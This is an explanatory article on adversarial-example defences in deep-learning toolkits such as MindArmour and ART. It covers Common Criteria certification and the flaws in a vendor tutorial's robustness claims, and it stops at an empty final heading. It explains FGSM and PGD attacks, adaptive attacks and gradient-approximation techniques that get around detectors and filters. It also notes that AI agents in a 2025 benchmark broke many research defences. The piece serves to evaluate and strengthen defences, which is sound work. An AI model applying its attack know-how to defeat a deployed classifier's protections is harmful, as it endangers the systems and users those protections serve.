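# Adversarial-example defences in deep-learning toolkits: what certification tests and what it leaves untested

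## Adversarial examples, defences and certificates: the basics

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person would still get it right. Researchers showed in 2013 that neural networks for image recognition are vulnerable to such inputs. Several deep-learning toolkits, the software libraries in which engineers build and train neural networks, now include modules meant to protect models against them. Huawei has had this protection evaluated, and its toolkit MindSpore, together with the security library MindArmour, holds certificates under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a module needs some vocabulary from both machine learning and product certification, where the word "certified" has different meanings.

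### An altered image and a budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a panda and added a faint pattern to it. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon.

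Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples work because many tiny changes add up. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With 150,000 inputs (roughly a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels), m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum grows by 10.5, although no single input has changed visibly. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a model that handles grainy pictures well may still fail on adversarial ones.

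The symbol ε stands for the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, it usually applies per pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. This is a bound on the L∞ norm of the change. Other budgets limit the overall size of the change (L2) or the number of altered pixels (L0). Some papers give ε on the 0–255 scale of image files and others on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second.

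A budget is a stand-in for "a person would not be fooled", and it can be a poor one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the range of pixel values can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label. Real attackers also need not respect a budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing a perturbation. A test within a per-pixel budget gives little information about such changes.

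Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and, in NIST's definition, the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, although NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attacks lie in between. An attacker without access to the target can also make adversarial examples against another model and try them on the target, since different models often make the same mistakes; these are called replayed examples. Evaluators assume white-box access to test against the worst case. This assumption is more realistic for an open-source toolkit, because anyone can read the defence's code.

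### FGSM and PGD

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower its loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on an input x with correct label y. A white-box attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to x, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which to change each pixel and how steeply the loss rises as a result.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step and spends the whole budget on it:

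x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection, Proj, moves any pixel that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value. For a per-pixel budget, this means clipping each pixel to the range from x − ε to x + ε. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a tester can repeat it from several starting points and keep the most damaging result.

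Take one pixel with the value 120 on the 0–255 scale and a budget of 8, so that it may end anywhere between 112 and 128. Suppose that at the original image the loss rises as this pixel gets brighter. FGSM sets the pixel to 120 + 8 = 128 and stops. Now run PGD with seven steps of size 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for training, from a random start at 125:

| Step | Sign of the gradient | After the step | After projection |
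|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | − | 124 | 124 |
| 5 | − | 122 | 122 |
| 6 | − | 120 | 120 |
| 7 | − | 118 | 118 |

The sign changes at step 3 because the gradient at this pixel depends on the other pixels, which have also been changing. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image and ends at 128, while PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and ends at 118. If the loss were exactly linear, the sign would never change, and with enough steps both attacks would reach the same value. The more the loss curves within the budget, the more of the possible increase in loss FGSM misses.

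### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The second number means little without the attack and the budget, as the results of Mądry and colleagues for a single defended network show. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8:

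| Attack | Model the attack was computed on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The defended network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The defended network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The defended network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained defended copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An undefended copy | 86.0% |

A vendor could truthfully report either 86% or 46% accuracy "under PGD" for this network. The higher figure comes from adversarial examples generated against an undefended copy, which hardly affect the defended network. Any measured robust accuracy is also only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack within the same budget can lower it.

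The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The same architecture reached 95.2% accuracy on such images when Mądry and colleagues trained it on unaltered images only, about eight points more than the defended version. NIST describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

### Three kinds of shipped defence

According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), most published defences train the model on adversarial examples, detect and reject such inputs, or try to remove the perturbation from the input. In a toolkit, these approaches appear as adversarial training, detectors and input filters.

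Adversarial training changes the model's parameters. Mądry and colleagues state its goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, and E is the average over the data. The attacker's task is the inner part, finding the perturbation within the budget that increases the loss most, while the developer's is the outer part, choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current network, and then performs an ordinary training step on the altered images with their correct labels. With seven PGD steps per batch, this takes roughly eight times the computation of normal training.

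No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the quality of the defence depends on the attack used to approximate the solution. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples of handwritten digits and cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large budgets had no robustness to PGD, because FGSM produces a narrow set of examples to which the network can overfit. As evidence for PGD, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

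A detector leaves the model unchanged and adds a check on whether to accept each input. An input filter also leaves the model unchanged, but alters every input before the model receives it, for example by smoothing or compression. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used the same filters for both purposes, reducing the number of colour levels or blurring neighbouring pixels together. Their detector ran the model on the original and filtered images and flagged the input if the two predictions differed by more than a threshold. Against eleven attacks, it caught 98% of adversarial examples on handwritten digits and 85% on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, with false alarms on about 5% of legitimate inputs. Detectors and filters are attractive to ship because neither requires retraining the model.

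All eleven attacks in those figures, however, came from attackers who ignored the filters, and Xu and colleagues left robustness against better-informed attackers to further work. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Such attacks matter because a defence can stop a standard attack without removing the model's errors. In gradient masking, for example, the defence hides the gradients that PGD follows, but the adversarial examples remain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Its attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defences' own authors had set, and four of the seven, taken alone, fell to 0% accuracy. Testing a defence with an adaptive attack is not enough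 to show that it is robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen defences it studied, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation by their authors. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, contrary to the view of Tramèr and colleagues that no one could. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest ensemble of agents available in 2025 broke 37% of real research defences and 87% of simplified teaching versions. A vendor can no longer assume that an adaptive attack needs skilled labour.

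### How a Common Criteria certificate comes about

The Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, give developers a common form for stating what a product does for security and give laboratories a common way of checking it. The developer first writes a security target, which identifies the target of evaluation, meaning the exact product and version together with its user guidance. The security target also lists the threats considered, the assumptions about the setting in which customers will use the product, and the security functional requirements, which are testable statements of what the product must do. The standard contains a catalogue of these requirements, and the developer may write new ones, called "extended" requirements, where the catalogue has nothing suitable.

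A laboratory then tests the product against the security target. In the Dutch scheme, described in *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024), the laboratory is a commercial company licensed by the certification body TrustCB. The licence requires accreditation under ISO 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. The laboratory's staff examine the developer's documents, repeat developer tests, add their own and try to break the product. They record the results in an evaluation technical report, which stays confidential because it contains proprietary information. TrustCB oversees this work, issues the certificate and publishes a shorter certification report. By issuing the certificate, TrustCB asserts that the product meets the requirements in the product's own security target. The result covers only the version evaluated, and Brown advises customers to decide when they will want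 a reassessment, because attack methods keep developing.

Certificates also carry an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines these levels as packages of checks that increase in rigour, scope and depth, though people easily mistake them for grades of protection. At EAL2, the laboratory works from a basic description of the design and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with "basic" potential could exploit. At EAL4, it also receives a more detailed design and the source code, and it assumes an attacker with "enhanced-basic" potential. Attack potential combines expertise, resources and opportunity. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the developer added further checks, for instance on how it handles reports of flaws.

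None of this makes the requirements in the security target stricter. Suppose a developer requires that a model with its defence classify at least 30% of attacked images correctly. If the laboratory's testers find an attack that lowers the figure from 60% to 35%, the product still passes, at EAL2 or at EAL7, because Part 1 of the Common Criteria defines an exploitable vulnerability as a weakness that someone can use to violate the functional requirements. A product with a stricter requirement and a lower level could well protect better. The introduction to Part 1 also warns that an evaluation has meaning only in the context of the properties and methods involved, and that unsuitable ones can lead to "meaningless evaluation results". That wording dates from the 2022 edition. A fifth edition of Part 1 followed in May 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*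 (2026). The laboratory in Brown's report still worked to version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, from 2017.

### Certified robustness

In machine learning, "certified" usually means proven. A model f has certified robustness at an input x, for a budget ε, if there is a proof that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ within the budget. No attack within that budget can then change the model's answer, however well the attacker knows the defence. The proof does not show that the answer is correct, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

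One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most frequent prediction. NIST notes that it gives provable robustness for L2 budgets even on large image collections, though typically for only part of the test inputs and with some loss of accuracy. Formal verification uses software to check the network's possible outputs by logical methods, which requires heavy computation.

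A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version of a product and is based on documents and tests. A toolkit can hold one for its defences even if no model it produces has certified robustness, and a model can have certified robustness at a given perturbation budget even if no laboratory has ever evaluated the software around it.

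## Listing the defences a toolkit ships

Judging a toolkit's protection starts with finding out which defences it contains. A reader can look these up in the API reference, the part of the documentation that lists the classes, or ready-made units of code, that a programmer can use. MindArmour, MindSpore's toolkit, has its defences in two modules, one for adversarial training and one for detectors. MindSpore's overview of MindArmour also covers privacy tools, encryption of model files and detection of changes in the input data.

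For each defence, it helps to record its name, its kind, its source paper, its default settings, any limits in the documentation and the last maintenance. The entry for MindArmour 1.9's PGD training class would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | ProjectedAdversarialDefense |
| Kind | Adversarial training |
| Source paper | Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) |
| Default settings | Per-pixel budget of 0.3, five steps of 0.1, half of each batch altered |
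| Stated limits | None |
| Last maintenance | No change to this class in the release notes from 1.9.0 to 2.0.0 |

The source paper is worth opening because it describes the attacks and data on which the inventors tested the method. Links to source papers are sometimes wrong. MindSpore's code for this class cites the right authors and title but links to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017), the source paper for MindArmour's FGSM training class.

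### Adversarial training in MindArmour

MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.defenses* lists five classes. The simplest, AdversarialDefense, runs a training step on whatever inputs the user supplies. Its code, in MindSpore's *Adversarial Defense*, creates no adversarial examples, so a user who supplies unaltered images gets ordinary training.

AdversarialDefenseWithAttacks creates adversarial examples using a list of attacks that the user supplies. For each batch, it picks half of the inputs at random, divides them equally among the attacks, replaces them with the resulting adversarial examples and trains on the mixed batch. With a batch of 16 and two attacks, FGSM and PGD, the model trains on four FGSM examples, four PGD examples and eight unaltered inputs. The number of inputs per attack is rounded down, so with three attacks only six of the 16 inputs change.

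Two further classes are versions of this one with the attack already chosen. ProjectedAdversarialDefense uses PGD. According to MindSpore's description, NaturalAdversarialDefense trains on FGSM examples, with a default budget of 0.1. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with naturally occurring errors.

The fifth class, EnsembleAdversarialDefense, passes all its settings to AdversarialDefenseWithAttacks and behaves identically. Ensemble adversarial training, despite the similar name, is a different technique. The web guide *Adversarial Defenses* explains that its examples come from other, already trained models. The five classes in the API reference therefore amount to one ordinary training step and one adversarial-training procedure with different attacks.

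MindArmour assumes pixel values from 0 to 1, so a default budget of 0.3 corresponds to about 77 of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. Mądry and colleagues used 8 steps for CIFAR-10, nearly ten times fewer. A budget of 0.3 suits handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) started their attacks at 0.3 for digits and 0.008 for CIFAR-10. Anyone training on colour photographs should set the budget themselves.

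MindArmour's defaults also differ from the published method by leaving half of each batch unaltered, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images. A user can change this setting, but the paper's accuracy figures do not apply to a model trained with the defaults. NaturalAdversarialDefense calls for further caution because FGSM training is weak against PGD.

### Detectors in MindArmour

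The API reference for version 1.9, MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors*, lists six detectors. Five examine inputs directly, and the sixth combines the verdicts of others.

**ErrorBasedDetector** comes from *MagNet* by Meng and Chen (2017). It uses an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. An auto-encoder trained on normal images should rebuild them well and unusual ones badly, so the detector flags an input if the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds a threshold.

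**DivergenceBasedDetector**, also from *MagNet*, compares the classifier's predictions for the original and rebuilt inputs instead of comparing their pixels. It measures the difference between the two sets of class probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when no class has a nonzero probability in both.

**RegionBasedDetector** is based on the idea that adversarial examples lie close to the boundary between two classes. It takes ten random points from a region around the input and flags the input if their most common label differs from the input's own. It sets the region's size by widening it in steps of 0.01 until the majority vote does worse than the model alone on legitimate, labelled inputs. The source paper is *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-Based Classification*.

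**SimilarityDetector** looks for attacks in progress. It stores earlier queries in compressed form and flags a new one that is unusually close to them, because many black-box attacks send long series of nearly identical inputs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) call this approach stateful detection. An attacker who prepares an adversarial example on another machine, either with white-box access or by transferring it from a different model, may need only one query, leaving no series to detect.

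**SpatialSmoothing** blurs the input and flags it if the model's prediction changes too much. The page cites no source paper, but Xu and colleagues used the same idea in their detector.

**EnsembleDetector** combines other detectors and flags an input if a majority of them do, if all of them do, or if any of them does. The last rule catches the most attacks but also passes on every detector's false alarms. If two detectors independently raise false alarms on 1% and 5% of legitimate inputs, this rule raises them on about 6%.

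MindArmour ships the detection methods, but the user has to supply the trained networks they depend on:

| Detector | What the user supplies | Default false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| ErrorBasedDetector | A trained auto-encoder | 1% |
| DivergenceBasedDetector | A trained auto-encoder and the classifier | 1% |
| RegionBasedDetector | The classifier and labelled inputs | No rate; allows no loss of accuracy when setting the region |
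| SimilarityDetector | An encoder and at least 1,000 inputs | 0.1% |
| SpatialSmoothing | The classifier | 5% |
| EnsembleDetector | Detectors that the user has already fitted | Depends on the detectors |

The percentages are target rejection rates for legitimate inputs, used to set the detection threshold, and users can change most of them. At 5%, a service that handles a million legitimate inputs a day would reject about 50,000 of them. These settings don't indicate how many adversarial examples a detector catches, and the page contains no detection rates.

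### Where the code and the description differ

MindArmour is open source, so a user can compare each description with the code. The code for three of the detectors includes behaviour that the API reference does not mention.

According to its description, SpatialSmoothing uses Gaussian, median and mean filters. MindSpore's code contains only a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value among its neighbours. A setting meant to switch between local and non-local smoothing has no effect. The filter also treats the whole batch as a single array. With the default window and a batch of colour images, each new value is the median of 81 values, some of which come from the images before and after it in the batch. Whether the detector flags an image can therefore depend on the other images in the batch. The code for version 1.8, in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors.spatial_smoothing*,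 is the same as in a later release, so version 1.9 very likely behaves the same way.

MindSpore's RegionBasedDetector does not handle images correctly. According to *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors.region_based_detector*, it generates a nearby point by drawing one random number for each entry along the input's first dimension. For a plain list of features, each feature gets its own random change, as intended. A greyscale image in the usual 1 × 32 × 32 format gets one random number for all its pixels, so the detector only makes the whole image lighter or darker. For a 3 × 32 × 32 colour image, the calculation stops with an error because the array of random numbers and the image have incompatible shapes. To use the detector on images, the user would have to flatten them first and have the model restore their shape.

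The third problem is how ErrorBasedDetector sets its threshold. In MindSpore's code for version 1.5, it sorts the reconstruction errors of the legitimate inputs and, given 1,000 of them, uses the tenth largest as the threshold. With fewer than 100 inputs, the position in the list rounds to zero and the code picks the smallest error instead, so the detector flags nearly everything. Users of later versions should check for this, especially since the example in the 1.9 documentation fits the detector on only four inputs.

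Those examples don't show that the defences work either. The arrays named "adv", for adversarial, and "original" both contain random numbers and have no connection to each other. In most of the examples, the model just adds the input to itself. The EnsembleDetector example fits the region-based detector on the "adv" array, then runs the ensemble on that same array to detect adversarial examples. It never fits the error-based detector. Such examples are common in API references and help users learn how to call a function, but a buyer could mistake them for a demonstration of protection. Measured results are in MindArmour's tutorial, which reports accuracy figures for a defended model.

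### Other toolkits

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018. Nicolae and Sinn (2018), in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, said that ART's focus on defences distinguished it from similar projects. ART's home page lists TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and several other deep-learning frameworks as supported, but not Baidu's PaddlePaddle.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor* module includes 16 defences, counting the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of a defence as one. By default, five of them work only during training and leave the model's inputs unaltered in use. CutMix, Cutout and Mixup cut out or combine parts of training images, Gaussian augmentation adds noise to them, and label smoothing makes the labels less certain.

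Most of the others are input filters in the strict sense. Feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels, and spatial smoothing follow Xu and colleagues. Others compress images, audio or video, or resample audio. Total variance minimisation, which Guo and colleagues (2018) studied as a defence, rebuilds a smoother image from a random selection of pixels. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues (2018), and Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues (2018), use a generative model to replace the input with a similar one that looks more like the training data. InverseGAN is a variant of this approach. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues (2018), represents each pixel value as a series of steps, like the marks on a thermometer.

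Some filters in ART have little or no effect at their default settings. Feature squeezing keeps 8 bits per colour channel by default, which is what an ordinary image file already has. The detector that Sharma and Chen examined used 1 bit for digits and 5 bits for CIFAR-10. InverseGAN is switched off by default for both training and prediction, so attaching it to a model without changing those settings gives no protection.

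Many filters are not differentiable, so an attack cannot compute a gradient through them. To help with testing, ART by default runs the filter normally but computes the gradient as if the filter left the input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues introduced this technique as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It works because a filter usually produces an image very similar to the original, so the approximate gradient still points in a useful direction.

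Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes three detectors in *art.defences.detector.evasion*. Two are networks that the user trains to distinguish clean from adversarial examples, one using the inputs and the other using the values inside one layer of the classifier. The user has to provide the adversarial examples, so what these detectors learn depends on the attacks chosen. The third needs no training and applies a method by McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013) to search a layer for groups of values that are unusual compared with clean data.

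AdverTorch is a smaller library for PyTorch. Its defences page lists seven input filters: four that smooth the image, one that applies JPEG compression, one that reduces the number of colour levels and one that turns each value black or white. Filters with the same name can differ between toolkits. JPEG compression has a default quality of 75 in AdverTorch and 50 in ART, so a test result for one does not apply to the other.

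Alibi Detect, from the company Seldon, offers a detector that also corrects inputs. Seldon's page *Adversarial Auto-Encoder* describes an auto-encoder that, unlike MagNet's, does not have to rebuild the image accurately. It is trained to make the classifier give the same class probabilities for the rebuilt input as for the original. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the detector flags the input and the classifier uses the rebuilt version. The example on the page sets the threshold so that 5% of the training inputs exceed it. The method comes from *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020).

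Some toolkits provide a defence only as example code. MathWorks' *Train Image Classification Network Robust to Adversarial Examples* demonstrates adversarial training with FGSM in MATLAB. An inventory should include such examples because engineers copy them into products, though the engineers then have to maintain the copied code themselves.

### Warnings in the documentation

ART's documentation is the most open about limits. Ten of its 16 preprocessing entries ask users to "keep in mind the limitations of defences" and link to a general guide on evaluation. Nine of the ten also link to a paper on the limitations of the particular defence, but the paper does not always fit:

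| ART entries | Linked paper | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, spatial smoothing | Sharma and Chen | Partly |
| CutMix, Cutout, Mixup | Sharma and Chen | No |
| JPEG compression, PixelDefend, thermometer encoding, total variance minimisation | Athalye and colleagues | Yes |
| Label smoothing | None | – |
| Gaussian augmentation, InverseGAN, Defense-GAN, MP3 compression, resampling, video compression | None, and no warning | – |

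Sharma and Chen studied only the feature-squeezing detector of Xu and colleagues, which they bypassed with stronger versions of known attacks. ART's feature squeezing and spatial smoothing modules use similar filters but, unlike that detector, don't reject any inputs, so the paper's results are relevant to them but don't test them directly. The paper is also linked from CutMix, but it contains no evidence about CutMix, Cutout or Mixup, which are a different kind of defence.

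Users would also be wrong to take a missing warning as a good sign. ART gives none for Defense-GAN, even though Athalye and colleagues examined it in the same paper that ART links to in its PixelDefend entry. ART's page on detectors has no warnings either.

MindArmour's pages on detectors and adversarial training contain no such warning, and neither does AdverTorch's defences page, although the library has a separate tutorial on bypassing such filters. Seldon's page describes an attack as "neutralised" because a perturbation designed for the original input should not work on the version the auto-encoder rebuilds. This reasoning applies to an attacker who targets only the classifier. The page does not discuss an adaptive attacker, who can target the classifier and the auto-encoder together.

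A toolkit's documentation can include a short, specific warning. *How to Create Defenses*, a guide to HEART, another library for testing and defending models, warns that attacks may still succeed against a defended model. Its example code also prints clean and robust accuracy together (75% and 33% for the undefended model), so users have a baseline for judging whether a defence helps.

### Maintenance in 2026

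Attack methods keep improving, so a defence that nobody maintains becomes less reliable even if its code still runs. MindArmour's release notes suggest that work on its defences had largely stopped by version 1.9. The only change listed in the notes for 1.9.0 was Chinese documentation for a feature unrelated to these defences. Version 1.9.1, according to the release list, fixed one attack method and improved another. In May 2025, the latest version in MindSpore's *Release Notes* for the library was 2.0.0, which added a version check and required newer supporting software. A January 2026 mirror of the MindArmour repository shows no files less than about three years old, although a mirror can lag behind the original.

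Changes to attacks belong in the inventory too, since they can alter a defence. For example, MindArmour 1.2.1 fixed a bug in the library's PGD attack, which ProjectedAdversarialDefense uses to generate its training examples. A model trained before such a fix may therefore differ from one trained after it.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) appears to be active. In June 2026, its home page described the library as "under continuous development", but this does not show which defences the developers have updated. For any toolkit, including AdverTorch and Alibi Detect, a user should check the dates of the latest release and the latest change to the particular defence, because documentation can stay online long after development ends.

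### Modules and source papers

The table lists all the defences in MindArmour 1.9 and a selection from the other toolkits.

| Toolkit | Module | Kind | Source paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindArmour | AdversarialDefense | Adversarial training, with examples from the user | None given |
| MindArmour | AdversarialDefenseWithAttacks | Adversarial training | None given |
| MindArmour | EnsembleAdversarialDefense | Adversarial training | None given |
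| MindArmour | NaturalAdversarialDefense | Adversarial training with FGSM | Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017) |
| MindArmour | ProjectedAdversarialDefense | Adversarial training with PGD | Mądry and colleagues (2017) |
| MindArmour | ErrorBasedDetector | Detector | Meng and Chen (2017) |
| MindArmour | DivergenceBasedDetector | Detector | Meng and Chen (2017) |
| MindArmour | RegionBasedDetector | Detector | *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-Based Classification* |
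| MindArmour | SimilarityDetector | Detector for series of queries | Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) |
| MindArmour | SpatialSmoothing | Detector | None given; similar to Xu and colleagues (2017) |
| MindArmour | EnsembleDetector | Combination of detectors | None given |
| ART | FeatureSqueezing, SpatialSmoothing | Input filters | Xu and colleagues (2017) |
| ART | TotalVarMin | Input filter | Guo and colleagues (2018) |
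| ART | PixelDefend | Input filter | Song and colleagues (2018) |
| ART | DefenseGAN | Input filter | Samangouei and colleagues (2018) |
| ART | ThermometerEncoding | Input filter, also applied in training | Buckman and colleagues (2018) |
| ART | SubsetScanningDetector | Detector | McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013) |
| AdverTorch | Seven smoothing, compression and colour-reduction modules | Input filters | None given |
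| Alibi Detect | AdversarialAE | Detector and input filter | *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) |

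## Checking a documented defence claim

Toolkit documentation often gives a model's accuracy under attack before and after a defence. Such figures can be correct and still be poor evidence of protection, because they depend on how the developers ran the test. Anyone who can read a short Python script can make four checks:

| Question | Good answer |
|---|---|
| What data did the developers fit the defence on? | Training data only, with none of the test images |
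| Which model did they attack? | The defended model, after they had finished training it |
| Which attack and budget did they use? | An attack with many steps, and a budget that suits the data |
| What did they leave out? | Nothing important: clean accuracy, the number of images, the variation between runs and results for other attacks are all there |

The text of a tutorial rarely covers all of this, so the code is the better place to look.

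### The claim in MindArmour's tutorial

MindSpore's *Improving Model Security with NAD Algorithm* is the official tutorial for version 1.3. NAD is short for Natural Adversarial Defense, MindArmour's FGSM training class. The tutorial applies it to LeNet-5, a small image classifier, and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The code has five steps:

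1. Train the network on the training images for ten epochs, or passes through the data.
2. Measure its accuracy on the test images.
3. Attack it using FGSM with a budget of 0.3, and store the altered test images as adv_data.
4. Train the same network for ten more epochs with NAD, again with a budget of 0.3.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test images and on adv_data.

| | Unaltered test images | adv_data |
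|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 98.9% | 5.2% |
| After the defence | 97.4% | 85.6% |

According to MindSpore's documentation, the defence reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 95% to 14%, "effectively defending against adversarial examples". The code does not support that conclusion, because it trains the defence on the test images, never attacks the defended network, and uses only a single-step attack.

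### Training on the test images

Test images are useful because the network has not trained on them. In step 4, however, the code passes test_inputs and test_labels to the defence's training function, and step 5 scores the result on those same images and correct labels. A high score may therefore only mean that the network has memorised the answers.

The overlap extends to the adversarial examples. NAD replaces half of each batch with FGSM examples that it computes against the current network. At the start of step 4, that network is still almost the undefended one, so the first examples are nearly identical to the corresponding images in adv_data. The network therefore trains on correctly labelled close copies of some of the adversarial examples used to test it.

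Clean accuracy also falls, seemingly by only 1.5 points. But the 97.4% comes from images the network has just trained on, so the loss on new images could be larger.

MindSpore kept the test-data fault through several versions of the tutorial. The early Chinese version, MindSpore's *模型安全* ("Model Security"), already has it. An English version for release 0.7, MindSpore's *Model Security*, and the Chinese tutorial for release 1.7, MindSpore's *使用NAD算法提升模型安全性*, have the same fault and the same results as version 1.3. A later example script, which still has the copyright line Huawei (2019), avoids the fault by loading the training images again and training the defence on those.

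| Version | Images for training the defence | Network attacked | Accuracy on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Chinese tutorial | 96 test images | Undefended | 52.2% |
| 0.7, 1.3 and 1.7 | 9,984 test images | Undefended | 85.6% |
| Later script | Training images | Undefended | None given |

The early tutorial also called the defence effective, although the network still misclassified 48% of the adversarial examples. "Effective" evidently did not mean that the network had reached any particular accuracy.

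### Replaying old adversarial examples

All these versions, including the corrected script, have the replay fault, which means that they compute the adversarial examples before training the defence and then replay them on the defended network. An adversarial example exploits the weaknesses of the model the attacker made it for. Training changes the model, so the old examples may stop working even if new ones would be just as easy to make.

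An invented classifier of two-pixel images illustrates an extreme case of this. The undefended version classifies an image with pixels a and b correctly if a − b > 0, and the defended version does so if a + b − 0.8 > 0. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3.

| Input | a | b | Undefended: a − b | Defended: a + b − 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 (right) | 0.2 (right) |
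| Made against the undefended classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 (wrong) | 0.2 (right) |
| Made against the defended classifier | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 (right) | −0.4 (wrong) |

The defended classifier is exactly as easy to fool as the undefended one, but a tester who only replays the old example would conclude that the defence works perfectly.

Real defences often help a little, so the results are less extreme. As a hypothetical case, suppose a tester takes 100 images and tries both a replayed and a fresh adversarial example of each on the defended model:

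| | Fresh example: right | Fresh example: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed example: right | 38 | 48 | 86 |
| Replayed example: wrong | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Suppose the model scores 86% on the replayed examples and 40% on the fresh ones. The tester should report the share of images that the model gets right both times, say 38%, because an attacker needs only one example that works. The defended network of Mądry and colleagues showed a similar gap between replayed and fresh examples.

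MindArmour's figure of 85.6% therefore shows only that most adversarial examples made for the old network no longer fool the new one. That would matter if attackers had an outdated copy of the model and could not get or imitate the current one. A user can correct the replay fault by generating the adversarial examples again after step 4, which takes a line or two of code.

### The attack and its budget

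Testing on fresh examples would not be enough if they still came from FGSM. NAD trains on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3, and the tutorial tests with the same attack and budget, so the test covers only the attack used in training. Because FGSM training gives little protection against PGD, the defended network could do well against fresh FGSM examples and still fail almost completely against an attack with more steps.

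The budget also needs checking against the data. According to the tutorial, the original and altered images show little visible difference, but their measured structural similarity averages only 0.33, where identical images would score 1. Digits can remain readable after such a change, but a result on digits is weak evidence about photographs, which need a much smaller budget.

### Checking the arithmetic

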